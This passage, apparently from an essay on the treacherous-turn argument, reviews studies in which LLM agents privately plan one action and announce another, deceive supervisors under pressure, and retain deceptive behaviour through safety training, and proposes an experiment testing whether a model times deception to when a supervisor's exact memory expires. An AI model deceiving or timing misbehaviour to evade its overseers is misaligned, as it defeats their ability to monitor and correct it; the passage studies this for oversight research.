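Researchers have found some of what such a plan would need. The agents in Shi and colleagues' games could privately intend one action, publicly announce another, and then carry out the first. The same study cites two 2024 papers, by Hubinger and colleagues and by Greenblatt and colleagues, as evidence that deceptive behaviour can persist through safety training. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to deceive, so their paper is much better evidence about whether safety training would remove such behaviour than about how often it would arise.

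The AI agents in the experiments mostly misled others when it was useful at that moment, and did so openly enough for a supervisor or a written plan to reveal it. In the worst conditions, an overseer who could read the private plans in the games would have caught more than 90% of the broken promises before they happened. The experiments don't show an AI system giving up something now to mislead an overseer later. The clearest evidence of anyone giving something up to shape a learner comes from people using a music player.

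The main reason not to read too much into these studies is that researchers constructed the settings to produce the behaviour. Xu and colleagues chose their events from social science research on what leads people to deceive. The Red agents in the city had the task of misleading others, and the agents in the games had instructions to do as well as possible for themselves. None of the agents had a goal of its own that extended beyond the experiment. Some of these systems also lacked the consistency that a months-long plan requires. Qwen3-4B lost track of its own destination after conflicting advice, which makes it a poor candidate for a treacherous turn, but it is far too small to show whether the same is true of larger models.

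A defender of the argument can correctly reply that a system capable of waiting successfully would look harmless in all of these experiments. But then a clean record can't count as evidence for the argument either. If no observation could reduce the overseers' suspicion, they would be like an agent with a dogmatic prior and would have to reject safe systems forever.

We can get some evidence of deliberate delay because AI systems should plan badly before they learn to plan well. A less capable system might try to wait but misjudge when a test is over, or make it obvious that its good behavior is for show. Bostrom anticipated this and warned that it could also mislead people, because a falling rate of incidents may mean only that later systems have become better at choosing when to misbehave.

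Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o deceived its supervisor more as pressure rose from low to high, but less when the pressure became critical. At that point it often responded with statements about being honest and reliable. The researchers don't claim that it recognized a test, and the emergency may have triggered habits from its safety training. Either way, an overseer who used only the highest-pressure scenarios would have overestimated its honesty in milder ones.

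A more direct experiment would vary the supervisor's horizon and check whether the timing of the deception changed with it. The supervisor in this simulation remembers the most recent exchanges word for word and keeps only summaries of older ones. Researchers could tell the consultant how long the exact record lasts and vary that length between projects. If a model were timing its deception, it would contradict its earlier work mainly after the exact record had expired, and therefore later when the record lasted longer. If it were only reacting to pressure, the contradictions would follow the events regardless of how long the record lasted.
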